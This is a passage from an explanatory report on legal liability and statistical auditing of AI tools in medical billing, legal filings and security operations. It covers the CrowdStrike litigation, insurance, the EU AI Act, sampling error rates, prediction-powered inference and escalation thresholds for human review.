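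Late delivery is a weak excuse, because a lawyer who has no time to check a filing can refuse to sign it or ask the court for an extension. If courts routinely accepted it, firms would have a reason to send drafts late. Taking responsibility is a better ground for leniency, though the ruling did not clear the lawyer of the violation. In all these cases, courts held local counsel to a duty of their own and differed mainly over the punishment, so a local lawyer who signs in 2026 without opening the cited cases depends on the judge for leniency.

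### Security failures and contract caps

No rule like Rule 11 requires anyone to certify that a security alert was harmless. When a company's own agent wrongly closes an alert, the company bears the losses it suffers and may also face claims from customers whose data leaked. Those claims generally depend on whether the company's security was reasonable. The EU's data protection law similarly requires measures "appropriate" to the risk, but doesn't specify who or what must review each alert.

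If an outside vendor caused the damage, the customer's first obstacle to recovering its losses is the contract. Security vendors typically exclude liability for some kinds of loss, such as lost profits, and cap it for the rest. After the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability was under $10 million (Fortune, 2024). If the lawyer is right, Delta would bear at least 98% of the loss.

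This is why Delta's lawsuit, filed in Georgia in October 2024, depends heavily on the difference between negligence and gross negligence. Negligence is failing to take reasonable care. Gross negligence in Georgia is failing to take even the slight care that a careless person would take, and a contract generally cannot protect a company from liability for it. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing and did not release it in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

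Delta also has to get past the economic loss rule, which generally stops a customer who has lost only money from suing for negligence over something the contract already covers. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the claims of gross negligence and computer trespass go ahead. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reported that she pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. Georgia judges can dismiss a claim only if they are certain it cannot succeed, so the ruling does not show that Delta is likely to win. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the ruling suggests that the contract would still cap any damages.

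The case was still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, according to CrowdStrike's report for the quarter ending in April 2026. CrowdStrike sued Delta in return, and blames Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and Delta's refusal of help. Ilia Kolochenko, an expert quoted by Security Management, warned that contract terms like these can leave a customer with a "nominal victory" that costs more than it brings in.

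Passengers did worse than Delta. They had no contract with CrowdStrike, and a federal court dismissed their class action in June 2025. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in May 2026. CrowdStrike still incurred about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after insurance, based on the combined figures in its *Commitments and Contingencies* and the later quarterly report. The single-computer test that Delta describes would have prevented much of that expense.

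Other courts may be open to similar claims. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss the crypto lender Celsius's claims of negligence and gross negligence against Cloudflare over access keys for another company's platform. None of these cases involves an AI agent. But a vendor would have trouble showing a jury that it had taken care if its agent could isolate any machine on a customer's network, with no staged release and no list of protected machines.

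### Can the vendor take the risk?

McGuireWoods found that standard terms usually leave losses with the customer rather than the AI vendor, though a hospital or law firm might try to get an indemnity from the vendor. Many billing vendors put all responsibility for compliance on the provider, and some require the provider to indemnify the vendor. A government lawyer could then use the contract as evidence that the hospital knew of the tool's limits before it submitted any claims.

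Larger customers can negotiate better terms. Snell & Wilmer recommends asking for promises about the model's performance, rights to audit it, cooperation in investigations and an indemnity. A cap on the vendor's liability can still make the indemnity nearly worthless. If a hospital pays $300,000 a year for coding software and the cap is one year's fees, the vendor would cover at most 75% of a $400,000 settlement and about 2% of the $14.9 million in the earlier example. The government can pursue the hospital in either case, and the hospital must then try to recover the money from a vendor that may be small or insolvent.

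The vendor can also be directly liable to the government, because the False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another person to submit a false claim. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a maker of medical records software, paid $155 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had concealed faults in its product and so caused doctors to claim federal incentive payments they were not entitled to. A coding vendor that knew its model added unsupported diagnoses, and kept selling it as accurate, could face a similar case, and the provider that submitted the claims might still be liable too.

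Product liability offers limited help with automated errors. It can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence, but US courts have often treated software as a service, and they generally do not allow these claims for purely financial loss. Delta's suit went ahead without its product liability claim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damage to property, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. A patient injured by defective software might therefore benefit, but a hospital facing a repayment demand or a law firm facing a sanction would not.

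Insurance coverage for AI errors is becoming harder to predict. A general liability policy mainly covers injury and property damage, so an error in a bill or legal brief falls under professional liability insurance, and an outage under cyber insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It could remove cover for almost any claim connected with the use of AI. Some specialist insurers, however, sell policies that cover losses when an AI system performs badly.

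An organisation whose renewed policy includes one of the broad exclusions could lose cover for work it had insured for years because software now does part of it. Policies also commonly exclude fines and deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance is least useful in the cases with the worst penalties. Even without an AI exclusion, payment may be slow. In July 2026 United Airlines was still in court with its cyber insurer over the CrowdStrike outage two years earlier. The insurer argued that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

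### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than any of these US laws to regulating the review itself. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

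These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Most of the work in billing offices, law firms and SOCs also falls outside the list:

| Use | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Public authority decides whether to grant, cut or reclaim benefits | Yes |
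| Insurer sets prices or assesses risk for health or life cover | Yes |
| Private insurer decides whether to pay a claim | Not listed as such |
| Hospital codes its bills | Generally no |
| Judge researches or applies the law | Yes |
| Law firm drafts a filing | No |
| SOC triages alerts | Generally no |

The Act exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, which could seem to cover security tools, but according to the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. A scheme like Robodebt might also fall outside the Act, despite involving public benefits, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

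EU data protection law already gives people some protection against decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people have a right to have a person intervene. These protections could help a patient whose insurer's software refuses a claim. As with the US state laws that require a clinician to decide, much depends on whether the person who intervenes really reconsiders the case.

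### Records as a defence and as evidence

A provider that audits its software can show regulators that it took the rules seriously. But if the audit finds errors, the provider must correct them and repay any overpayments. If it does nothing, the audit becomes some of the best evidence against it. McGuireWoods likewise describes the system's logs as both tools for compliance and a record of what the provider knew.

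The law partly prevents managers from protecting themselves by not looking for errors, because avoiding the facts after a warning is deliberate ignorance. The incentive to investigate is still weaker than it would be if offices expected to pay the full statutory penalties. Suppose an office suspects that it has received $200,000 too much. It can investigate and repay that amount, or stay silent. If getting caught would mean settling for double, or $400,000, silence saves money on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 50%. That threshold falls to about 1.3% if the office expects to pay the full statutory minimum of $14.9 million.

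This leaves out legal fees, the risk of exclusion from Medicare and the fact that it is wrong to keep the money. The chance of getting caught is also rising. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 False Claims Act cases in the 2025 fiscal year, and a whistleblower whose case succeeds usually receives between 15% and 30% of the recovery. Many are insiders who can read the logs. Snell & Wilmer reports that the Justice Department's new data centre for healthcare fraud opened one case within five days of its data analysis. That case concerned services nobody had provided, though, which are easier to spot than a doubtful diagnosis code.

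Some organisations commission audits through their lawyers, hoping that legal privilege will keep the results confidential. Privilege can protect the lawyer's advice, but it does not protect the underlying facts or remove the duty to repay. After *SuperValu*, a provider will often want to prove what it honestly believed, and if it relies on its lawyers' advice to do so, it generally has to disclose that advice. Reports on security breaches may also have to be disclosed. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's analysis of its data breach, even though the bank had arranged for its lawyers to receive the report.

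The choice of whether to keep records of checks is easier for a law firm. Rule 11 already requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, so a firm gains little by not knowing that a citation is false. A dated record of who opened each case and which passage supports the argument would mostly help the firm, provided that someone had actually opened the cases.

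## Measuring the error rate by sampling

A person can estimate roughly how often the software is wrong by checking a random sample of a few hundred finished items against the medical record, the cited case or the security logs. Random selection gives every item the same chance of being checked, including those nobody complained about. Appeals data cannot provide this estimate because they cover only decisions that someone contested.

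A sampling audit estimates a process's error rate but corrects few of the errors. If 1% of 10,000 claims are wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about four of them, and the other 96 will stay uncorrected. The audit is useful if its result leads someone to fix a rule, search for similar claims or switch the software off.

### What a sample can prove

Suppose a coder checks $n$ random claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out error rates that would make the result less than 5% likely, so the highest rate still in play satisfies:

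$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. The limits are higher than many managers would expect:

| Items checked, all correct | Error rate could still be | Errors that allows in 10,000 items | Checking time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 15 hours |
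| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 150 hours |

The total number of items hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. A sample of 3,000 with no errors supports the same 0.1% upper limit on the error rate whether it comes from 100,000 claims or 10 million, so a large office can review a smaller share of its claims than a small one to support the same limit.

If the sample does contain errors, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is:

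$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the sample that was wrong. With 48 errors in 2,400 items, the formula gives 2%, with a range of 1.4% to 2.6%. The formula becomes unreliable when there are only a few errors. For two errors in 100, it gives a range of −0.7% to 4.7%, but an error rate can't be negative. An exact calculation based on the binomial distribution gives 0.2% to 7.0%, and free online calculators can do this calculation.

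Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn about a related mistake. Lawyers often ask for a sample "with a 2% margin of error", which requires about 2,400 documents. That margin is two percentage points of the whole collection, so if only 2% of the documents are of interest, the margin is as large as the quantity the lawyers want to measure. The exact interval is narrower (1.48% to 2.65% if 48 of the 2,400 sampled documents are of interest), but nobody can calculate it until the reviewers have finished.

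### Faults that a simple sample misses

A simple random sample is good at estimating the overall error rate and bad at finding a small systematic error. Suppose one faulty rule spoils 0.5% of an office's claims, or 50 out of 10,000 a day. The chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one of them is:

$$1-0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

The office would need to check about 600 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad claim. A single one also looks like an isolated mistake, so the auditor may record an error rate of 1% and investigate no further.

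Stratified sampling deals with this by grouping claims, for example by the rule, code or note template that produced them, and drawing a separate sample from each group. If a fault affects every claim from one clinic's template, one claim from that template is enough to reveal it. If it affects half of them, a sample of five has a 97% chance of including a bad one.

Stratifying does not always save work, though. An office that checks five claims from each of 200 templates has to check 1,000, more than the 600 it would need in a simple sample. Stratifying helps when the groups are very small or when the office has a reason to look at some before others. If it changed ten templates this month, checking five claims from each would take two and a half hours for the 50 claims.

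The groups also have to match the cause of the error. At UCHealth, the alleged overcharges came from a rule that counted vital-signs checks. An audit that sorted emergency visits by hospital would have mixed the affected visits with properly coded ones. An audit of the visits that reached the top code through that rule would soon have found some patients who were not very ill. Nobody can list every possible cause in advance, so it makes sense to keep auditing a simple random sample as well.

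An office that samples small groups heavily has to correct for this when it estimates the overall rate. It should multiply each group's error rate by the group's share of all claims, $W_h$, and add up the results:

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Say an auditor finds ten errors in ten claims from a template that produces 0.5% of the volume, and one error in 100 claims from everything else. Pooling the samples gives 11 errors in 110 claims, or 10%. Weighting each error rate by its share of the volume gives $0.005 \times 100\% + 0.995 \times 1\%$, or about 1.5%. Both the 1.5% and the ten out of ten belong in the audit report, since the 1.5% alone would hide the template's fault.

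### Why closed alerts need planted attacks

Random sampling almost fails completely when the error is as rare as a missed attack. In the earlier SOC example, the agent closed about 9,790 alerts a day and missed one attack every two days. An analyst who audits 100 closed alerts a day will find a missed attack on average once in:

$$\frac{9{,}790}{100 \times 0.5} \approx 196 \text{ days}$$

At 45 minutes per alert, finding one missed attack takes 14,700 hours of work. If a team audits 3,000 closed alerts and finds no missed attacks, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly ten missed attacks a day. The agent in the example catches only 9.5 attacks a day, so the audit could not rule out that it misses half of all attacks.

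The team can instead stage harmless test attacks and count how many the agent flags. This tests the software the way planted errors test human reviewers. If the agent flags 95 of 100 staged attacks, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. A hundred tests are enough for a useful estimate because every one is an attack, whereas only about one in 20,000 closed alerts is.

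Staged attacks only measure how well the agent detects the kinds of attack the team thought to stage, so a random audit of closed alerts is still worth some effort. The audit should look for bad reasoning as well as missed attacks. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often closed alerts after searches that returned nothing. If 5% of closures are based on an empty search, a random sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and the team can correct the habit without waiting to discover an attack that the agent missed because of it.

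### How Medicare turns a sample into a bill

Federal auditors have long used samples to decide how much money to ask for. In March 2026 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes*, an audit of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, based on diagnosis codes the insurers report. The auditors examined a sample of 271 enrollee-years, each covering one member for one year. Medical records failed to support the diagnosis codes in 247 of them, which led to $769,195 in overpayments. From this the auditors estimated that the insurer had been overpaid by at least $7 million for 2018 and 2019, and recommended that it refund that amount.

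The 271 came from a group of 3,706 enrollee-years with high-risk diagnoses, according to Becker's *BCBS Alabama estimated to have received at least $7M in MA overpayments*. The simplest extrapolation multiplies the average overpayment by the size of that group:

$$\frac{\$769{,}195}{271} \times 3{,}706 \approx \$10.5 \text{ million}$$

The official figure is lower because HHS OIG normally asks for the lower end of a 90% confidence interval. That amount should fall below the true total 95% of the time, which resolves most of the uncertainty in the insurer's favor. Simple multiplication can also mislead if the auditors sampled some diagnoses more heavily than others. In a similar audit of HealthAssurance Pennsylvania, HHS OIG used a stratified sample of 269 enrollee-years across nine groups of diagnosis codes.

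The records failed to support 91% of the Alabama sample, but very little can be inferred from that about the insurer's diagnoses in general, because the auditors chose codes they already knew were prone to error. Codes for acute stroke, for example, are ones that doctors sometimes keep recording long after the stroke is over. Targeting such codes is a sensible way to recover money because almost every file the auditors open contains an overpayment. The extrapolation is also legitimate as long as it stops at the 3,706, but applying the 91% to all the insurer's members would be badly wrong. The insurer disputed some of the findings and asked the auditors to reconsider all of their recommendations.

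Legal limits on extrapolation can matter more than statistical ones. Auditing another insurer, BCN, HHS OIG estimated overpayments of at least $6.4 million for 2017 and 2018 but asked for only $3.4 million, because federal regulations restricted the use of extrapolation to recover money for years before 2018.

An error rate also differs from a financial loss. In an audit of a home care agency, 37 of 100 sampled claims were wrong but only seven led to new overpayments, according to Home Health Line's *OIG report flags claim mistakes caused by gaps in documentation review*. An office that tracked only money would miss most of those mistakes, but it would still need the amounts to decide which to fix first.

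### Thresholds in compliance agreements

A healthcare provider that settles a fraud case often signs a corporate integrity agreement. The provider accepts several years of monitoring, and in return the inspector general agrees not to seek to exclude it from federal health programmes. Most of these agreements require an outside reviewer to check a sample of the provider's paid claims.

Under some older agreements, the reviewer begins with a random sample of 50 claims, as HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs* explain. The reviewer adds up the overpayments, subtracts any underpayments and divides the result by the total amount paid. If this net error rate reaches 5%, the reviewer must draw a larger sample and trace how the errors arose. The provider then repays an amount extrapolated to all its claims. HHS OIG required the larger sample to estimate the overpayment to within 25%, with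 90% confidence, so the confidence interval for an estimate of $1 million could run from $750,000 to $1.25 million.

Fifty claims are too few for a 5% threshold to work well. If all claims are the same size and every wrong one is a complete overpayment, the reviewer must find at least three wrong claims to reach 5%. A provider with a true error rate of 5% would then escape the wider review 54% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would escape 11% of the time. Subtracting underpayments from overpayments also hides errors. If the software overbills by $500 and underbills by $400 in a sample worth $10,000, the net error rate is only 1%, even though the errors total $900.

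More recent agreements have no threshold. The reviewer checks 100 random claims, and the provider repays every overpayment in the sample. The reviewer must also investigate the cause of each overpayment and state what the extrapolated total might be. The provider must then decide whether the federal duty to return overpayments requires it to take more samples or repay the extrapolated total.

This is an improvement in one way, since an error rate of 4% no longer ends the matter. But it leaves the most expensive decision to the provider, and a sample of 100 still has only a 39% chance of including a claim with the fault that affects 0.5% of claims. An agreement that covered AI coding could reasonably add to the sample a few claims from each recently changed rule. The inspector general's new agreements do at least define generative AI and require providers to report how they use it, according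 to Kelly (2026) in *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements*.

The procedural details in these agreements are worth copying, even for an office that has never been in trouble. If the provider cannot find the record for a sampled claim, the reviewer must count the whole payment as an error and may not substitute another claim. Otherwise a provider could lower its measured error rate by losing the worst files. The inspector general also offers a free program, RAT-STATS, that selects claims at random and can reproduce the selection later from a starting number, so an outsider can confirm that nobody chose easy claims on purpose.

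### Sampling the documents nobody read

US litigants have to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Lawyers use keywords or software to pick out the documents that are probably relevant and discard the rest, mostly unread. To estimate what they missed, they can read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turns out to be relevant is called elusion.

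In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered this test in a dispute over the price of a drug for infants with seizures. The drug company objected that the test would be expensive but offered no evidence of the cost. The court found the test reasonable and proportionate, and noted that parties often "would rather not know" what they have missed, because a bad result means more work.

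A low elusion rate can be misleading. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a search that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant. Its elusion rate is 1%, which sounds excellent. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found, is a more useful measure, and it requires estimates of how many relevant documents the search found and how many it missed.

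The same court set out a way to measure it in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), with Grossman as special master. A party that uses software to exclude documents from review draws 500 documents that its reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded. The 3,000 documents are mixed together, and a lawyer who knows the case judges each one without knowing which group it came from.

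Suppose the lawyer's judgements give these results:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 200,000 | 400 of 500 | 160,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 100,000 | 50 of 500 | 10,000 |
| Software excluded | 3,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 60,000 |

$$\text{recall} = \frac{160{,}000}{160{,}000+10{,}000+60{,}000} \approx 70\%$$

Only 2% of the documents the software excluded were relevant, yet the search as a whole missed 30% of the relevant documents. Under the court's order, a recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review but does not prove one, because it also matters whether the missed documents contain anything new. For example, missing one email in which someone admits to fixing prices is worse than missing forty copies of the same newsletter.

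Recall estimates become imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues work through a case with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains ten relevant ones, so the estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, though the calculation is easy to check and does not make the product look good. The problem is more extreme in a SOC, where the agent in the earlier example has an elusion rate of about 0.005% and still misses 5% of attacks.

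### Combining AI grades with human grades

Human checking is the expensive part of all these methods, but replacing it with a second AI system that grades every item gives a wrong average if that system is biased. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this shortcut on several real datasets in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), and in every case the resulting confidence interval did not contain the true value. Poulet et al. (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, also warn that treating AI labels as real observations makes false findings more likely.

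Prediction-powered inference, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed, uses a small human sample to correct the AI's average. Let $f_i$ be the AI's grade for item $i$, with 1 for wrong and 0 for correct, and let $y_j$ be the human grade for item $j$ in a random sample of $n$ out of all $N$ items. The estimated error rate is:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - f_j\right)$$

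The first part is the mean AI grade across all items. The second is the mean difference between the human and AI grades in the sample, which measures how far off the AI is.

Take a billing office with 100,000 claims. The AI grader marks 7,500 of them as wrong, or 7.5%. Coders then check a random 1,000. Within that sample, the AI had marked 70 claims as wrong, and the coders mark 60. They agree on 54, so the AI wrongly flagged 16 claims and missed six. The mean difference is $(6-16)/1{,}000$, or −1 percentage point, and the estimate is:

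$$7.5\% - 1.0\% = 6.5\%$$

The coders' sample alone would have given an estimate of 6%. The combined estimate is higher because the AI found a lower error rate in the sample (7%) than in all the claims (7.5%), which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly less error-prone than the rest.

The combined estimate is also more precise. Its 95% interval is about 5.6% to 7.4%, compared with 4.5% to 7.5% from the coders' grades alone. To match that precision without the AI, coders would have to check about 2,600 claims instead of 1,000. At three minutes per claim, the AI saves roughly 80 hours of their time.

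The saving depends on how well the AI agrees with the coders. If the AI graded at random, this basic version would be less precise than the human sample alone. Later versions therefore multiply the AI's grades by a weight in both parts of the formula and reduce the weight if the grades are poor. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as the human grades alone.

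The sample that people grade still has to be random. An office cannot reuse the claims that its software escalated, since those are harder than average and the AI's mistakes on them will not be typical. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results did not influence which items people graded. Some newer versions relax this assumption.

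The method also doesn't help much with rare faults that the grader cannot detect. If the grader uses the same model as the coding agent, it may well accept the agent's wrong codes. If it misses a fault that affects 0.05% of claims, there is a 61% chance that none of those claims is among the 1,000 that people check, and the correction for that fault is then zero. Stratified samples and planted errors are better for finding such faults.

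### When the graders disagree

All these calculations treat the human grade as correct, but qualified people often disagree. Grossman and Cormack report that when one competent team marks documents as relevant, a second will agree on no more than about 70% of them. This is one reason the court in the chicken case did not expect recall close to 100%. Medical coders also often disagree on complex cases.

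Grader mistakes matter most when true errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are wrong. A coder who catches 80% of the wrong claims, but also marks 3% of the correct ones as wrong, would report 80 real errors and 297 false ones. The measured error rate would be 3.8% instead of 1%, and a bigger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise. If the office knows how often its graders make each kind of mistake, it can correct the figure:

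$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false-mark rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-mark rate}} = \frac{3.77\% - 3\%}{80\% - 3\%} = 1\%$$

To learn those rates, the office needs a panel of experts to regrade some of the claims, including ones the first coder passed. The correction is also sensitive to errors in those rates. If the false-mark rate were really 3.5%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of about 0.35%.

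Overall agreement is a poor check on graders. Two graders who each mark a random 2% of claims as wrong will agree on 96% of all claims, because both pass nearly everything. A more informative measure is the share of claims marked wrong by one grader that the other also marks wrong, which here is only 2%.

Having two people grade each sampled item and sending their disagreements to a third would reduce these mistakes, at somewhat more than double the cost. The graders should not see the software's answer first, because such answers strongly sway people. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which graders see the original answer where it differs from theirs and may change their minds. This catches honest slips but can also reintroduce automation bias. They advise logging every change, and an office would do well to report the error rate both before and after the second pass.

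Some disagreements have no right answer, such as the one over the sleep apnoea code that Yock and colleagues considered defensible. An office could record such items as "arguable" and report the error rate as a range, for example 2% if only clear errors count and 5% if every arguable code counts too. A range is less tidy than a single number but harder to manipulate by choosing a lenient grader.

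### Charts that detect drift

An error rate describes one version of the software working on one mix of items. Ahmadia and colleagues advise measuring again if the instructions or the type of documents change, or if the vendor updates the model. Each new measurement should use a new sample, because a team that tests its instructions on the same sample it used to improve them will get an error rate that is too low.

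Not every change comes with an announcement, so an office also needs a continuous check. Factories have used control charts for this since the 1920s. The office checks a random sample of $n$ items every week and plots the share that are wrong. If the normal error rate is $\bar p$, it investigates any week above:

$$\bar p + 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

With a normal error rate of 2% and a weekly sample of 200 claims, the limit is just under 5%, so ten or more errors set off an investigation. False alarms would occur about once in two and a half years. But if a model update doubles the error rate to 4%, the sample has only a 28% chance of crossing the limit each week, so the office will take three or four weeks on average to notice. At 10,000 claims a day, that delay could mean more than 3,000 extra wrong claims.

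A cumulative chart is better at picking up a small rise that lasts. Each week the office subtracts an allowance, say six, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Counts of 8, 9, 7 and 9 errors in four successive weeks would all be below the ordinary limit of ten. But the running total would go 2, 5, 6, 9, and an alarm set at eight would go off in the fourth week.

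When the office knows the date of a change, it can take larger samples immediately before and after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, it needs about 1,140 claims from each period. Any AI grader that helps with the checking should stay the same throughout, since an update to the grader can look like a change in the coding software. If the grader has to change, people need to grade a fresh sample to correct it.

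A single chart for the whole office, like a simple random sample, can miss a failure confined to a small part of the work. If a new template that accounts for 0.5% of the volume starts producing only wrong claims, the overall error rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, well within the normal weekly variation. A chart of that template alone would reveal the failure in the first week, because every claim sampled would be wrong.

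## Choosing which cases a person reviews

A random audit measures a billing office's error rate but corrects few of the errors. To stop errors before they take effect, the office has to send items to a person for review, and since reviewers can't read everything, it needs a rule for choosing which items to send.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that an item is wrong, $L$ the loss if the error goes through, $a$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of the review. The software should escalate the item if:

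$$p \times L \times a > c$$

Certified coders in Taiwan take an average of 22 minutes per inpatient record, according to Dai and colleagues. At $33 an hour, that is about $12. If a wrong claim costs $500 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is:

$$p > \frac{\$12}{\$500 \times 0.8} = 3\%$$

Reviewing a claim with a 2% chance of error would prevent an expected loss of only $8, so the office should leave it unreviewed. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. With such a reviewer, the threshold would be 2.4%. The threshold is higher for a less reliable reviewer because each review prevents less loss.

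The threshold moves a long way with the circumstances:

| Situation | Loss | Catch rate | Cost of review | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $500 | 80% | $12 | 3% |
| Error that is cheap to reverse | $40 | 80% | $12 | 37.5% |
| Action that nobody can undo | $50,000 | 80% | $12 | 0.03% |
| Tired reviewers | $500 | 40% | $12 | 6% |
| Review that displaces another worth $30 | $500 | 80% | $30 | 7.5% |

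The 0.03% threshold for the irreversible action is too low to use. An office would need about 10,000 checks without an error to show that the risk was below it, so in practice a person should approve every such action. In security work, the drawbacks of review also include any harm an attacker does while the alert waits.

The last row covers an overloaded team. Suppose 2,000 items a day exceed the 3% threshold, but the five reviewers in the earlier example can check only 800 properly. If they check all 2,000, they have 72 seconds for each and will catch fewer errors. They would do better to rank the items by the loss a review would prevent and check only the top 800. If reviewing the 800th item would prevent a $30 loss, any other review must prevent a loss of more than $30 to take its place. When some items take longer than others, the ranking should use the loss prevented per minute of review.

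Reviewers can also spoil correct work. If a reviewer wrongly changes 1% of correct claims, and each such change also costs $500, the 3% threshold rises to about 4.2%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation, based on environmental data, in which the software alone was right 92.7% of the time. Escalating cases as if the reviewer were perfect lowered accuracy to 91.3% when the reviewer was 90% accurate, and raised it to 93.6% when the reviewer was 95% accurate.

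### Where the chance of error comes from

The easiest way to estimate $p$ is to prompt the model for its confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agents that answered audit questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent had to give its confidence. Some of Google's Gemini models gave 100% on up to 73% of cases. Even in the half of cases where an agent's confidence was highest, 16% to 26% of its answers were wrong, depending on the agent. *PEDANTIC* (2025) found a similar problem in patent examination, where agents' confidence was mostly very high or very low and did not match their accuracy well.

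The software can also process an item several times, or in several ways, and escalate it if the answers disagree. In the security test by Tsegai and colleagues, escalating every alert flagged by any of the five common agent designs would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), while the best single design caught only about 60%. It would also have escalated 14% of the harmless alerts, or about 1,400 a day in the earlier SOC example. All five designs missed the other 26 attack alerts, so disagreement could not have revealed them. Taking a majority vote discards the disagreement. One of the designs did this with three runs and missed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

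A model may also give high confidence scores to kinds of items that were absent from its training data. Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, trained models on Portuguese certificates and set aside the last six months of 2021 for a further test. Those months included 64 codes that did not appear in the earlier data. The researchers excluded the affected certificates from the test, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a registry can't exclude them. A simple safeguard is to escalate any item with a code, template or type of device missing from the records people have already checked, whatever the model's confidence score.

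Past errors are often the most useful evidence. If an audit finds three errors in 50 claims from one template, the estimated error rate is 6%. That is above the 3% threshold, so a person reviews every claim from that template until someone fixes the template. A new template should start with full review. By the rule of three, about 100 correct claims in a row bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 3%.

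An office can combine these signals by training a small model on audited items to predict which items are wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation. The model's inputs include flags for missing evidence and gaps in the written policy. The system then compares the prediction with a threshold based on the costs of errors and reviews.

Letting the language model decide when to escalate is unwise. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as loan approval, along with evidence of how accurate their predictions were likely to be. Two tended to go ahead once the likely accuracy passed about 55%, while others usually escalated even at 90%. Larger models were not consistently more cautious. When told that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 63.9% of the time, barely more than without that information. When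 it also used extended reasoning, the rate rose to 78.8%. Newer models may do better, but ordinary software can compare a probability with a threshold correctly every time.

### Calibration and how to test it

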